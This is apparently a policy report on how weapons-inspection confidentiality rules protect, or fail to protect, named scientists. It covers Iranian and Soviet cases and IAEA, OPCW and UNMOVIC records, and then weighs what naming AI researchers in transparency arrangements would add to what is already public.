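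Iran treated the nuclear scientist Amiri as a hero in public, then secretly detained and tried him. It first admitted this in August 2016, after executing him, according to The Jordan Times' *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery* (2016). A court had convicted him of spying for the United States. The judiciary's spokesman said Amiri had access to secret information and links with America, Firstpost reported. His mother told BBC Persian the legal process had been unfair, according to Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist* (2016).

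Nobody outside the two governments knows how much Amiri told the Americans. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016), summarizing the Guardian's report, noted that it was unclear whether he went home willingly or because of threats to his family. If threats brought him back, Iran did not need a foreign record to make them, since it already knew who his relatives were and where they lived.

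A personnel declaration would not increase the danger that a scientist like Amiri faces from his own government, because that government wrote it. An interview note could increase that danger a great deal, since it records what he said when none of the government's officials were listening. The declaration could be the more dangerous document if it reached a foreign killer, who might learn a new name from it but little of use from notes on a technical conversation. An inspectorate therefore has to guard interview notes against the inspected state at least as carefully as it guards personnel declarations against that state's enemies.

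No evidence connects Amiri's disappearance to the IAEA. His case shows how severely a state may punish a scientist for contact with a foreign government.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. To give them an alternative, Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Union set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. It supported about 74,000 people at more than 900 institutions, according to the National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013).

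The funders needed to know who the weapons scientists were. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the United States required 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons experience, and its officials looked for proposals that mostly employed senior weapons scientists. Participants declared their own experience. Their institute's director certified the declaration, and then so did the ministry that oversaw the institute.

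The declarations could be very specific. ISTC participants with nuclear weapons experience chose from nine codes, which GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reproduces. Code 4.5 meant work on detonators, and 4.7 meant equipment for nuclear testing. A similar centre in Ukraine had only one code for all nuclear weapons work. ISTC's *User Manual* (2020) lists just five broad fields, including nuclear, so the centre seems to have decided it could manage with less detail.

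The centres paid participants through their personal bank accounts, so the centres' records could link a scientist's name to an employer, a weapons speciality, a bank account and a daily rate of pay. This would be much more useful to a recruiter than a personnel declaration, and the recruiter could also infer from it who needed money. The same records could help a killer choose a target. Explosives experts were prominent on Israel's list of June 2025, and someone looking for their Russian counterparts could have started with the people who had entered code 4.5.

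#### What the auditors could not check

Even with all this information, American officials often could not tell who had worked on weapons. GAO analysed 97 projects in a related US Department of Energy programme, which paid participants through the Moscow and Ukrainian centres and an American foundation. It found that 54 percent of the 6,453 participants had claimed no weapons experience. Those participants received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals. At least 972 participants were born in 1970 or later and were probably too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons.

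The department had few ways to check the claims. ISTC officials told GAO that Russia refused to supply participants' résumés and that the ISTC relied on the institutes' certificates. Three American laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask about participants' backgrounds, so they used personal knowledge and anecdotes. One official was confident that a project on microorganisms supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited the Russian institute in July 2007, the project's leader said that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The department cancelled the project that month.

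A dispute over another project shows why a blank answer was hard to interpret. A government audit found that 90 percent of the people developing a detector for biological contamination had no weapons experience. Laboratory officials insisted that the audit was wrong and that participants had been ordered not to discuss their past. But GAO found that the project's leader and some of his colleagues had declared weapons experience on their payment forms, so any such orders had not stopped everyone from disclosing it.

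The lists of names were also unreliable. One project proposed 27 participants but paid 152, and GAO found no sign that the department had reviewed the additional people. On another, only five of the 24 people paid were on the department's approved list. An adversary with the approved list would have missed most of the participants and might have pursued people who never joined.

The programme therefore exposed people without reliably giving the funders the information they wanted. An adversary could use an accurate code to help select someone, and a false code could make a biologist who had never worked on weapons look like a weapons expert. The Ukrainian centre partly addressed the problem by interviewing a sample of participants each year to confirm their experience.

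#### What Russia's security services objected to

The FSB's main worry was that foreigners would use cooperation as cover for spying. In 2001 Nikolay Zelenkin, deputy head of its office in the closed nuclear city of Sarov, claimed that many "retired military officers" working for American laboratories were really from intelligence services. After each visit, his office analysed the questions the foreigners had asked. That year the FSB refused entry to about ten delegations, mostly from US laboratories.

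Bukharin, who quotes Zelenkin's interview, thought that the FSB's habit of assuming the worst pressured its officers to find spies even where there were none. But the FSB also feared that poverty was leading some Russians to offer secrets to foreign services unprompted, a reasonable concern when scientists were going unpaid. Zelenkin was speaking about American visitors in general, so his remarks are not evidence that anyone used ISTC's forms for recruitment.

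Other Russian critics complained that foreigners were using the programmes to steal the country's best ideas and brightest scientists. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reports that reviewers heard this from several institute heads and officials, but that most of the people they met supported ISTC. GAO later found evidence against the complaint about scientists. Officials at ten of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes it interviewed said that Department of Energy money helped them attract and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have moved to the West.

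Russia announced in August 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). Its ambassador in Washington, Sergei Kislyak, said the mission had been accomplished, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, suggested that security had also played a part. He said both the FSB and the FBI had long worried that scientists working together might accidentally reveal state secrets, and that the Russians considered the risk higher.

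#### What happened to the participants

None of these reviews describes anyone attacking, blackmailing or prosecuting a scientist because of information given to a science centre. The reviewers mainly asked whether the money reached the right people, so this is only weak evidence that no participant came to harm.

Cooperation with foreigners has since become more dangerous in Russia. In May 2024 a St Petersburg court sentenced Anatoly Maslov, a 77-year-old specialist in hypersonic physics, to 14 years in prison for treason (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024). Prosecutors accused him of giving a foreign government details of Russia's hypersonic weapons, which he denied. The Insider's *Science behind bars* reports that treason cases are brought especially against scientists in international projects, defence work and high-speed aerodynamics. ISTC funded research on high-speed aircraft in the 1990s,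 but no public evidence links these prosecutions to its grants.

The Russian state would probably learn little about such people from an ISTC leak, because its own ministries certified their declarations. These people are in more danger from a change in what the state punishes. If a later government regards foreign money as suspicious, a scientist who took it with official approval in 1996 cannot remove the record from the ministry's files.

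The FSB has also sought more control over new contacts. In 2025 Russian lawmakers were considering a bill that would require the FSB's approval for scientific cooperation with foreigners, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, whose country is at war with Russia, says that the FSB now controls a database of such work, and that the defence ministry and several other agencies had their own projects excluded. These agencies may have been protecting their independence as much as their secrets. If this account is right, the database covers economists and doctors but not the defence ministry's weapons scientists.

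## Confidentiality rules and how far they protect people

A scientist named in an inspector's files depends for protection on the inspecting body's confidentiality rules, which govern who may see, copy, share or publish what it collects and what happens after a breach. States wrote these rules mainly to protect factories and military sites. Most of the rules are broad enough to cover a name, but they let the state decide whether the name needs protecting and give the scientist no say.

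### The IAEA's rules

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets the basic duty of secrecy. It bars staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency" (quoted by Iran's state news agency, IRNA, 2021). A metallurgist's name could count as confidential information. But the director general's responsibilities include reporting to the Board, so the article does not stop him from naming the metallurgist in a report.

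Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, left out the qualifying phrase when he quoted the article in a long letter of complaint to Rafael Grossi. The IAEA circulated the letter as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The letter is still a useful guide to the rules because it quotes most of them.

The Staff Regulations are stricter with individual employees. Regulation 1.06 forbids them to tell any person or government what they know through their position, unless the information is already public, their duties require the disclosure or the director general authorises it. The duty continues after they leave. An inspector who gave a foreign intelligence officer the name of a scientist she had interviewed that day would break the rule, even if nobody had marked the name confidential. The exception for public information is risky, though, because a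 scientist's name may be public when the inspectors' interest in him is not.

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for most states' safeguards agreements, appears as Article 5 in Iran's. It requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets "and other confidential information". It also bars the agency from giving any state, organisation or person "any information obtained by it" in carrying out the agreement. The agency may, however, give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as its work requires. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board and the states concerned agree.

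Read literally, "any information" includes names, and information about a physicist is not information about nuclear material. The text therefore gave some support to Soltanieh's 2011 claim that naming scientists broke the agreement. The agency could answer that much of what it printed about Fakhrizadeh came from other governments, not from carrying out Iran's agreement. It could also point out that the Security Council had asked for all its safeguards reports on Iran, as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014) records, and that duties under the UN Charter override those in other treaties. That would justify sending the report to the Council, but not the Board's decision to publish it. No tribunal has ruled on either answer.

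Article 8 of Iran's agreement limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. It also lets Iran keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can read it without taking a copy. The article offers no such arrangement for a staff list. The model agreement's detailed procedure for names covers the inspectors, whose names, nationalities and qualifications the agency must send to the state for approval.

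Article 15 of the model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, requires "a stringent regime" to protect secrets. The regime must cover the handling of information, staff contracts and procedures for alleged breaches. The protocol's preamble also mentions respect for "the rights of individuals", which is the closest any of these texts comes to protecting a scientist, but a preamble does not create a duty by itself. Iran was not applying the protocol between February 2006 and January 2016, so it could not easily have relied on Article 15 during the killings of 2010 to 2012.

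The Board approved the detailed confidentiality rules in 1997. A state can ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the agency then cannot declassify it without that state's consent. This works reasonably well if the scientist and the government fear the same foreign enemy, but badly if the scientist fears his own government.

Iran has mostly used these rules to defend its facilities. According to Gharibabadi, its first formal complaint, in September 2005, asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attacks on nuclear plants. It sent another letter, the IAEA's *Communication Dated 8 June 2010 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2010), five months after the murder of Ali-Mohammadi. Gharibabadi wrote ten weeks after Fakhrizadeh's death, but none of his 13 proposals concerns scientists' names. He asked for less detail in reports, for example, and objected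 to the agency publishing quantities of nuclear material to the gram. Apart from a passing reference to "persons" in a sentence on national security, he did not mention the danger to people.

### The OPCW's classification levels and commission

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex with four parts, listed in acts.co.za's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. They cover general principles, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and breaches. Information is confidential if the state it came from says so, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention, but danger to a person is not a separate ground.

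The OPCW classifies information at three levels, depending on how much harm disclosure could do: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Fewer people may read documents at the higher levels. A chemist's name gets the same protection as the document it appears in. If a state marks a plant's declaration Restricted because the plant makes an ordinary solvent, the name of a former weapons chemist who now works there would be Restricted too.

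One rule in the Annex would keep some names out of the files. Inspectors may not record information they come across incidentally if it is unrelated to compliance. An inspector who sees a duty roster on a laboratory wall should therefore not copy it, unless it helps to check the declaration. The IAEA's duty to ask for only the minimum information is similar, but the OPCW's rule also covers what inspectors learn without asking.

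The OPCW's director-general must investigate when there is enough evidence of a breach, or when a state alleges one. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and they must keep confidential information secret even after the agreements expire. If a dispute involves both a state and the organisation, it can go to a commission of 20 people, four from each of the OPCW's regional groups. Gharibabadi wanted the IAEA to have a similar commission.

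The commission would not have helped scientists much. Only states can take part in its confidentiality disputes, and the Annex says that the OPCW is not liable for breaches committed by its staff. No public record shows that the commission has ever had to settle a case. That could mean the OPCW keeps secrets well, or that states seldom find enough evidence to make a complaint worthwhile.

### Names in biological weapons declarations

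The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, which are politically but not legally binding. For each main biodefence laboratory, the staffing questions cover the total number of staff, how many are military or civilian, and how many are scientists, engineers, technicians or support staff. They also cover the scientific disciplines represented, but not names.

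The same form also has a section for papers that the laboratory published in the past year, including their authors. The papers are already public, but listing their authors under a defence programme may reveal a role that a journal article did not make clear. Readers can also combine the answers from a small laboratory to learn about individuals. For example, a declaration might report four scientists, with virology among their disciplines, and list papers by three authors, one of whom is the only virologist. A reader would then know which person to approach about viruses and that one scientist did not publish.

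Scientists who do the most secret work are probably the least likely to appear in the forms, because they publish less. The forms therefore expose the more open scientists, and other states may learn little about the rest.

Each state decides whether to make its declaration public. The United States and Britain publish theirs, while some others allow only fellow members to read theirs. Before talks on adding inspections to the Convention collapsed in 2001, negotiators drafted confidentiality rules. One provision, which they had not yet agreed on, would have required confidential information to be removed from inspection reports before other states received them.

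### One name's path through the IAEA

Fakhrizadeh's name shows how an IAEA record can move from a closed file to the public. The table gives the usual route.

| Stage | Who may see the name | What still protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's notes | The inspector and colleagues on the case | Article 5 and the staff's duty of secrecy |
| Secretariat file | Safeguards staff who need it for their work | The same rules, and any classification |
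| Report to the Board | Officials of all member states | A label, and each government's own rules |
| Report to the Security Council | Council members, then anyone once the Council circulates it generally | Nothing after general circulation |
| Leak | Anyone who reads the news | Nothing |
| Derestriction | Anyone | Nothing |

Fakhrizadeh's file included a member state's report of his move to the Modjeh site, but it cannot have included notes of an interview with him. Only agency staff needed to see the information until 8 November, when the director general sent it to the Board and the Security Council. Article 5 allowed this only as far as the agency's work required. Once the agency decided to print his name, it could no longer control who learned it.

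The Board has 35 members, but many more governments can read its papers. Gharibabadi complained that, by Iran's figures, over 1,000 people from all the agency's member states could open restricted reports on its GovAtom website. He said some of them had left their countries' missions but still had active accounts. Israel has belonged to the IAEA since the 1950s, so its officials could lawfully read a report that named an Iranian scientist.

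The report's label, "For official use only", gave little protection. In a 1996 proposal, the agency's own staff admitted that nobody had ever defined the phrase and that governments applied their own rules to such documents. McIntosh and Burr obtained the proposal from outside the agency and published it in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*. The agency has limited the circulation of reports more tightly in the past. According to the proposal, some papers once bore the label "PARTICIPANTS only" and did not go to every member state.

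Leaks can defeat even these limits within hours. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet, quotes a confidential IAEA report on the day member states received it. In December 2020, Gharibabadi complained that a report based on a confidential Iranian letter had reached the media before Board members could find it, according to the Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*.

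The Board often later publishes its restricted reports on Iran. It released the November 2011 report after ten days. McIntosh and Burr found that a report of 19 February 2015 became public on 4 March, after one member state asked for its release during a Board meeting. IAEA (2025) became public at the Board meeting of 11 September 2025. The Council can also make a report public, as it did in 2014 when it circulated an IAEA report for general distribution 13 days after the report's date.

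The Board's ordinary policy, adopted in 1996 but never published, was to release most documents after two years. In practice it released very few, and in 2015 even the minutes of its 1950s meetings were still closed in Vienna. Documents about Iran, whose scientists other governments have been killing, come out fastest.

Files below the level of a Board report are much harder to access. McIntosh and Burr report that researchers could consult unclassified records more than 30 years old, while access to newer ones required the consent of the agency's head and the government concerned. The safeguards department's historical records were closed altogether, partly because the agency had no regular procedure for declassifying them. These restrictions keep historians from seeing scientists' names, but they don't protect the scientists from governments that learned the names earlier.

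### UNMOVIC's files after it closed

The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in June 2007 with Resolution 1762, which asked the UN secretary-general to keep strict control of any information in UNMOVIC's archive that could help someone build weapons or that governments had provided in confidence. The resolution did not mention Iraqi scientists. The list of 500 names might have qualified as information provided in confidence, but Iraq had handed it over because the Council required it to.

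The UN's general rules filled some of the gap by protecting people directly, which the inspection treaties do not do. Under a bulletin that the secretary-general issued in February 2007, a document is sensitive if its disclosure is likely to endanger a person's safety or invade their privacy. But the bulletin is an internal rule that a later secretary-general can change, and it doesn't bind the IAEA or the OPCW, which are separate organisations.

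The archive went to the UN's records office in New York, and outsiders cannot consult its sensitive files. The UN normally considers opening its records after 20 years. The December 2002 list reached that age in 2022, when many of the people on it could still have been alive and in need of protection.

An inspectorate can also easily lose track of what it holds. In August 2007, staff packing up the archive found sealed samples from an Iraqi chemical weapons plant in UNMOVIC's New York office, where they had been since 1996. An inventory listed one of them as phosgene, a poison gas. The office's weapons experts had overlooked the samples for 11 years, so they could also have overlooked a photocopied staff list.

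The IAEA's own records on Iraq stayed with the agency when UNMOVIC closed, and they presumably include the list of 430 key nuclear staff. The personnel files that David Kay's team copied in 1991 passed the IAEA's 30-year mark in 2021, so if the agency still holds them, only their classification keeps them closed. To release newer records, the agency would need the consent of Iraq's present government, but it would not ask the people in the files or their families.

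### Who can be punished for a leak

The IAEA can discipline or dismiss an employee who reveals a secret, but it has much less power over someone who has left. Iran repeatedly accused Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, of breaching confidentiality after he left. In a letter, Gharibabadi requested an investigation and asked whether former officials could still access GovAtom. The letter gives no example of anything Heinonen revealed, and no finding against him is public.

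Governments face even fewer consequences. The agency cannot fine a member state for leaking a report or dismiss its diplomats. Gharibabadi asked it to investigate breaches and remind members of their responsibilities, a mild request given that his country believed leaks had helped its enemies.

A victim's family could not easily sue the IAEA or its staff. Article XV of the agency's Statute provides for privileges and immunities, and the agreements that put it into effect protect the agency from lawsuits in national courts unless it waives its immunity. They also protect staff for what they do as part of their jobs. The director general can waive an employee's immunity, but the family cannot force a waiver.

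Iran itself has a better legal route, because its safeguards agreement allows either side to take most disputes to arbitration and provides for damage claims to be settled under international law. In December 2020, Gharibabadi promised legal action over the latest leak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. No public record shows that Iran has ever asked for arbitration about confidentiality. It may have doubted that it could prove who was responsible, or not wanted a tribunal to examine its own files.

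Difficulty of proof cannot be the whole explanation. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* reports that Iran objected to Grossi's public remarks about the location of its nuclear material and said the remarks could make the agency legally responsible. Because there was no doubt about who had spoken, a tribunal would only have had to decide whether the information was confidential and whether Grossi had a right to discuss it.

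#### The enrichment plan of 2016

Most leaks are harder to trace. In 2015, Amano assured Iranian lawmakers that the agency had a serious confidentiality regime and would follow it, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*. In June 2016, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, asked the agency to protect confidential information Iran was about to submit under its Additional Protocol. On 18 July, the Associated Press described a document that appeared to set out Iran's plans to introduce advanced centrifuges from 2027.

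Davenport (2016) reports in *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* that Iran then wrote to the agency, asking it to review how it gave experts access to secret information. On 29 July, the agency said it had replied "rejecting any statement implying that the agency has leaked information" about Iran's declarations. An American spokesman would not confirm that the document was genuine, but said that the IAEA and the six powers that negotiated the nuclear deal had reviewed Iran's research plan.

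At least seven parties besides Iran therefore knew the plan, and any of them could have leaked it. The Associated Press said it got the document from a diplomat, which suggests that a government leaked it, though the diplomat could have got it from someone at the agency. The agency's denial may well have been true, but it could speak only for its own staff and could not be certain even about them.

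An inspecting body is more likely to find a leaker if it records who opens each file and gives each government a slightly different copy, though a reporter can defeat the second method by paraphrasing the document. Neither method would make a name secret again, and a scientist cannot change his identity the way Iran could still change the machines in its enrichment plan before 2027.

#### Iran's complaint of September 2026

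Iran's complaint to the Board that breaches of confidentiality had aided sabotage was more serious, but contained less that could be checked. Its delegation made the complaint on 8 September, during a debate on nuclear security, in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna, 2026). The statement adds that the agency has a clear responsibility for such matters under its Statute.

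The statement does not identify a document, a date, a leaker or an act of sabotage. In 2016, Iran could at least cite a newspaper story and a particular declaration. The agency could not investigate the new accusation without more information.

When the Board discussed Iran's safeguards agreement the next day, Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, called the agency's reporting unprofessional and politically influenced but did not mention confidentiality. He was trying to defeat a resolution that mattered more to Iran. The Board passed it that day and reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

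### Secret from the public but open to governments

Even if everyone obeyed the rules, a name hidden from the public might still reach the government most likely to use it. American law distinguishes between keeping information from the public and keeping it from the IAEA. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, a company that asks for the first must make a separate request if it also wants the second.

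Inspection treaties give governments information because a state will not give up a weapon unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex therefore entitles members to the declarations they need to be confident that others are complying. Gharibabadi wanted the IAEA to send its reports on Iran only to members of the Board. That would have kept the reports from Israel whenever it was not on the Board, but not from the United States, which has a seat every year.

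The best defence of the confidentiality rules is that governments need the agency's conclusions much more than its files. Article 5 does not entitle any state to read an inspector's notes. The agency can leave a name out of a Board report, as it could have done with Fakhrizadeh's, and still keep it on file in Vienna in case staff need to question the person. Even when member governments can see a name, keeping it from the public has some value because it also keeps it from armed groups and blackmailers.

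This reply is weaker if governments can get the files by other means. Many inspectors and analysts worked for their governments before they joined the agency, and some return afterwards. A foreign intelligence service may also recruit one of them or break into the agency's computers. Hashemitabar's name reached the press even though the text of the November 2011 report left it out. Leaving names out of reports would mean that fewer governments learn them lawfully, but would not protect the files from a determined intelligence service.

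## What naming AI researchers would add to what is already public

Anyone who wanted to identify Iran's weapons designers had to steal files or recruit informers, but many of the people who build advanced AI models put their names on papers about them. An AI transparency arrangement, under which states or companies show others facts about their AI work, would therefore often record names that an adversary could already look up. Its marginal exposure, the risk it adds beyond what the adversary could learn elsewhere, depends on which names it collects and what information it includes about those people. It might involve a published list of key researchers, a confidential staff list, or a list of people inspectors want to interview.

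### What two academics learned about DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Three months later, Zegart and Johnston published *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), an analysis of the careers of the people behind it. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for the 223 names credited in the company's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 people, and past or present employers and universities for 201. The records showed who had worked in the United States, for how long, and where they went next.

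DeepSeek also identified its core contributors, marking 18 of 194 in the R1 paper and four of 39 in an earlier one. Those four were also core contributors to R1 and were among the 31 people who had worked on all five papers. The academics Zegart and Johnston narrowed 223 people to these four without seeing any confidential records, and they give their names.

The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model also listed contributors by job, crediting 148 people with research and engineering, 30 with data annotation (preparing examples for a model to learn from) and 17 with business and compliance. Without these labels, an adversary might have mistaken an annotator for a scientist.

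The same pair updated their work in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They counted 356 authors on seven papers and again found 31 people who had worked on every one. These are probably the same 31 people, since anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five, although the update used a stricter rule for including authors. The pair had affiliations for only 76 percent of the authors this time, compared with 90 percent a year earlier, so a published name does not always lead to a career history.

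Some of the career histories are probably wrong. The 2025 study placed DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at Otsuka, a drug company, which suggests that OpenAlex had confused some of them with people who share their names. Such an error would cause a recruiter little trouble, but it could lead someone planning violence to attack a person who has never worked on AI.

### Whether laboratories are publishing fewer names

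DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and its V3 paper 197, and the two papers added in the 2026 update brought in more than a hundred new people, so the company is not publishing fewer names. Practices vary at other companies. OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model lists 265 authors, by Zegart and Johnston's count. Google credited more than 3,000 people in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, while Anthropic issued its 2024 model card for Claude 3 under the company's name alone. These examples give no sign of a general decline in naming researchers, but they are too few to rule one out at a particular company.

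A very long list of names can protect people better than a short one. It is hard to tell who mattered from Google's list of 3,000, whereas DeepSeek's label singled out 18 people. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also made the important people easier to pick out, because it grouped contributors by task and identified team leads.

Researchers disclose a good deal about themselves. A professional networking profile usually lists an employer, earlier jobs and a speciality, and a conference programme can show which city a speaker will be in on a given day. Some senior staff also speak publicly on controversial matters. Fortune (2026) reported that after an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, two colleagues who lead teams there publicly confirmed parts of the warning. Both wrote under their own names, and either could have been identified by job title alone.

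### What usually stays private

Author lists are a poor guide to who holds the decisive know-how. Zegart and Johnston found that the o1 authors had an average of 4,403 citations but a median of 338, so a few famous academics account for most of the total. Those academics may or may not have been the people the project most needed. An engineer who knows why a large training run keeps failing and how to fix it may have published almost nothing.

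A company usually doesn't name the people who built a model until it releases the model, so someone working on an unreleased one may not be publicly linked to it. People who guard a company's computers have good reason not to advertise their work, and a model's author list may leave them out.

Companies also rarely publish which individuals have access to model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and a thief needs only one person who can reach the files, perhaps a junior engineer with debts. A list of people with access would therefore be far more useful to a blackmailer than a list of the company's best scientists.

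Home addresses can be easier to find than people would like. Local News Matters reported that a man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026 was carrying a document that purported to list the names and addresses of several AI executives and investors. Some of the addresses may have been wrong, and rich, well-known homeowners are easier to find than a researcher who has just rented a flat.

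### What each request would add

The table shows how the four parts of exposure apply to each request, assuming that the published list gives names and specialities and that the confidential list gives names, job titles and workplaces.

| What the adversary gains | Published list of key researchers | Confidential staff list, if it leaks | Named interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Little for authors of papers, more for staff who do not publish | Everyone who has never signed a paper | Usually little |
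| Role | Some, with official confirmation | A lot for security staff and unreleased projects | A lot, if the request gives a reason |
| Location | None beyond the employer | A workplace | Perhaps the time and place of the interview |
| Selection | A lot | Little, unless it shows rank or access | A lot |

An intelligence service that can repeat Zegart and Johnston's work can already guess which researchers matter. A published list would add only the difference between that guess and what the company knows. That difference could still be large, because the company knows, for example, who fixed a failing training run.

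The confidential staff list has far fewer readers but names many more people. Most of the danger is to staff whose names appear nowhere else. The details listed with each name matter as much as the name itself. An adversary would learn from job titles who works on an unreleased model, and a thief would learn from access rights whom to approach.

Naming an interviewee adds little to what is public when that person's name is already on the paper inspectors are asking about. It adds more when the interviewee is an engineer unknown outside their organization. The engineer's employer is usually the first to learn of the request, and may have its own reasons to worry about what the engineer will say.

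### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company gives an inspecting body a confidential list of 500 staff. An adversary can already identify 60 percent of them, and the list has a 10 percent chance of leaking to that adversary. All figures in this example are invented.

**Expected new identifications = 500 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.1 = 20**

The average of 20 names is slightly misleading, because the adversary would learn none nine times out of ten and all 200 otherwise. A company would need a plan for warning and protecting 200 people at once.

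Deleting the 300 names the adversary already knows would leave the expected number of new identifications at 20. To reduce that number, the company would have to leave off people the adversary has not heard of, or make the list harder to steal. Inspectors may object to leaving people off, since the unknown staff could be working on something the company has failed to declare.

Twenty identifications would also be expected to produce far fewer than 20 victims. If one identification in a thousand led to serious harm, the expected number of victims would be 0.02. The number of identifications also depends on the adversary. An intelligence service that already knew 95 percent of the staff would gain an average of 2.5 names. A lone attacker who knew almost none of them would gain more names but would be much less able to steal the list.

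The calculation counts only new names, so it gives zero if all 500 are already public, even if the list also ranks staff by importance. Suppose the project could not manage without ten of the 500. An adversary who could attack or recruit five people and chose them at random from the 500 would reach an average of 0.1 of the essential ten. If public clues such as DeepSeek's "core" label narrowed the field to 50 people, including all ten, the average would rise to one. With the company's ranking, all five could be among the essential ten.

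The ranking might also determine whether the adversary acts at all. A government that expected five attacks to reach only one essential person might decide they weren't worthwhile, but might change its mind if it could be sure that all five targets were essential. In that case, the ranking would have caused all five attacks without revealing any names.

A list can rank people without numbering them, for example by giving their pay grades or access levels. A list of "key researchers" also divides a company's staff into two ranks, because it leaves most of them out.

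### The London spying case

A criminal case in London in 2026 is a good test of the argument that keeping names secret is pointless if they are already public, because some of the targets had public careers.

On 12 November a jury at Woolwich Crown Court convicted Mostafa Sepahvand and Farhad Javadi Manesh of assisting a foreign intelligence service. Their targets included a founder member of UK Lawyers for Israel and two journalists at Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster that Tehran has banned, according to ABC News' *London court finds 2 Iranian men guilty of spying for Tehran* (2026). The surveillance ran from August 2024 to March 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran pair guilty of spying on London-based journalists 'for Tehran'* (2026). The jury also found that Sepahvand carried out the surveillance intending to commit serious violence. It acquitted Javadi Manesh of a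 related charge and a third man of all charges.

British police said the two men worked from files sent from Iran, which contained the targets' photographs, workplaces, cars and pets' names. Iran International (2026), whose staff were the targets, reported that somebody had used ChatGPT to gather part of this information. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reports that prosecutors accused the defendants themselves of using ChatGPT for research, and both accounts may be true.

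The argument is right that keeping a broadcaster's name off a list would have achieved nothing, since the planners could hear it on air. But names were not enough to plan an attack. Someone had to add details of their cars and workplaces, and Sepahvand then watched homes and workplaces while keeping in touch with contacts in Iran. This work gave the police more chances to catch him, and they stopped the plot before anyone was hurt.

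An inspecting body might collect some of the details in those files. A laboratory's car-park register or entry log would show what a researcher drives and when they leave work. Iraq complained in 1991 that inspectors were photographing its employees' number plates. A record like that would add more risk for a well-known AI researcher than a staff list would.

ChatGPT's part in the case weakens a different defence, the hope that scattered facts are safe because nobody will bother to collect them. But a chatbot searching the web can collect only what someone has put online. If a company has never published who can access its model weights, a confidential declaration could reveal information that a web search would not find.

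The case is limited evidence about AI researchers. The Iranian state had a long-standing grievance against these journalists, and it is unclear from the police account how much of the files came from ChatGPT.

### Recruiters and travel limits

So far, other employers have been the keenest to identify AI researchers. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a list of leading AI talent that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spent months compiling for recruitment. The list shows that a well-funded outsider can work out much of the ranking for itself. An intelligence service could do the same and then look for people with foreign connections. In the Hoover Institution's data, 80 DeepSeek authors have had an American affiliation, and most of them are now in China. Their former professors or colleagues could provide an introduction.

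China seems to take the risk seriously. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

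These measures protect researchers from foreign recruiters, but they also restrict the researchers' lives. A government could use an official list of key staff to decide whose passport to take next. Some Chinese researchers are more likely to lose their passports this way than to be assassinated, and their government would not need a leak to get the list, because it would have helped write it.

### Threats in the United States

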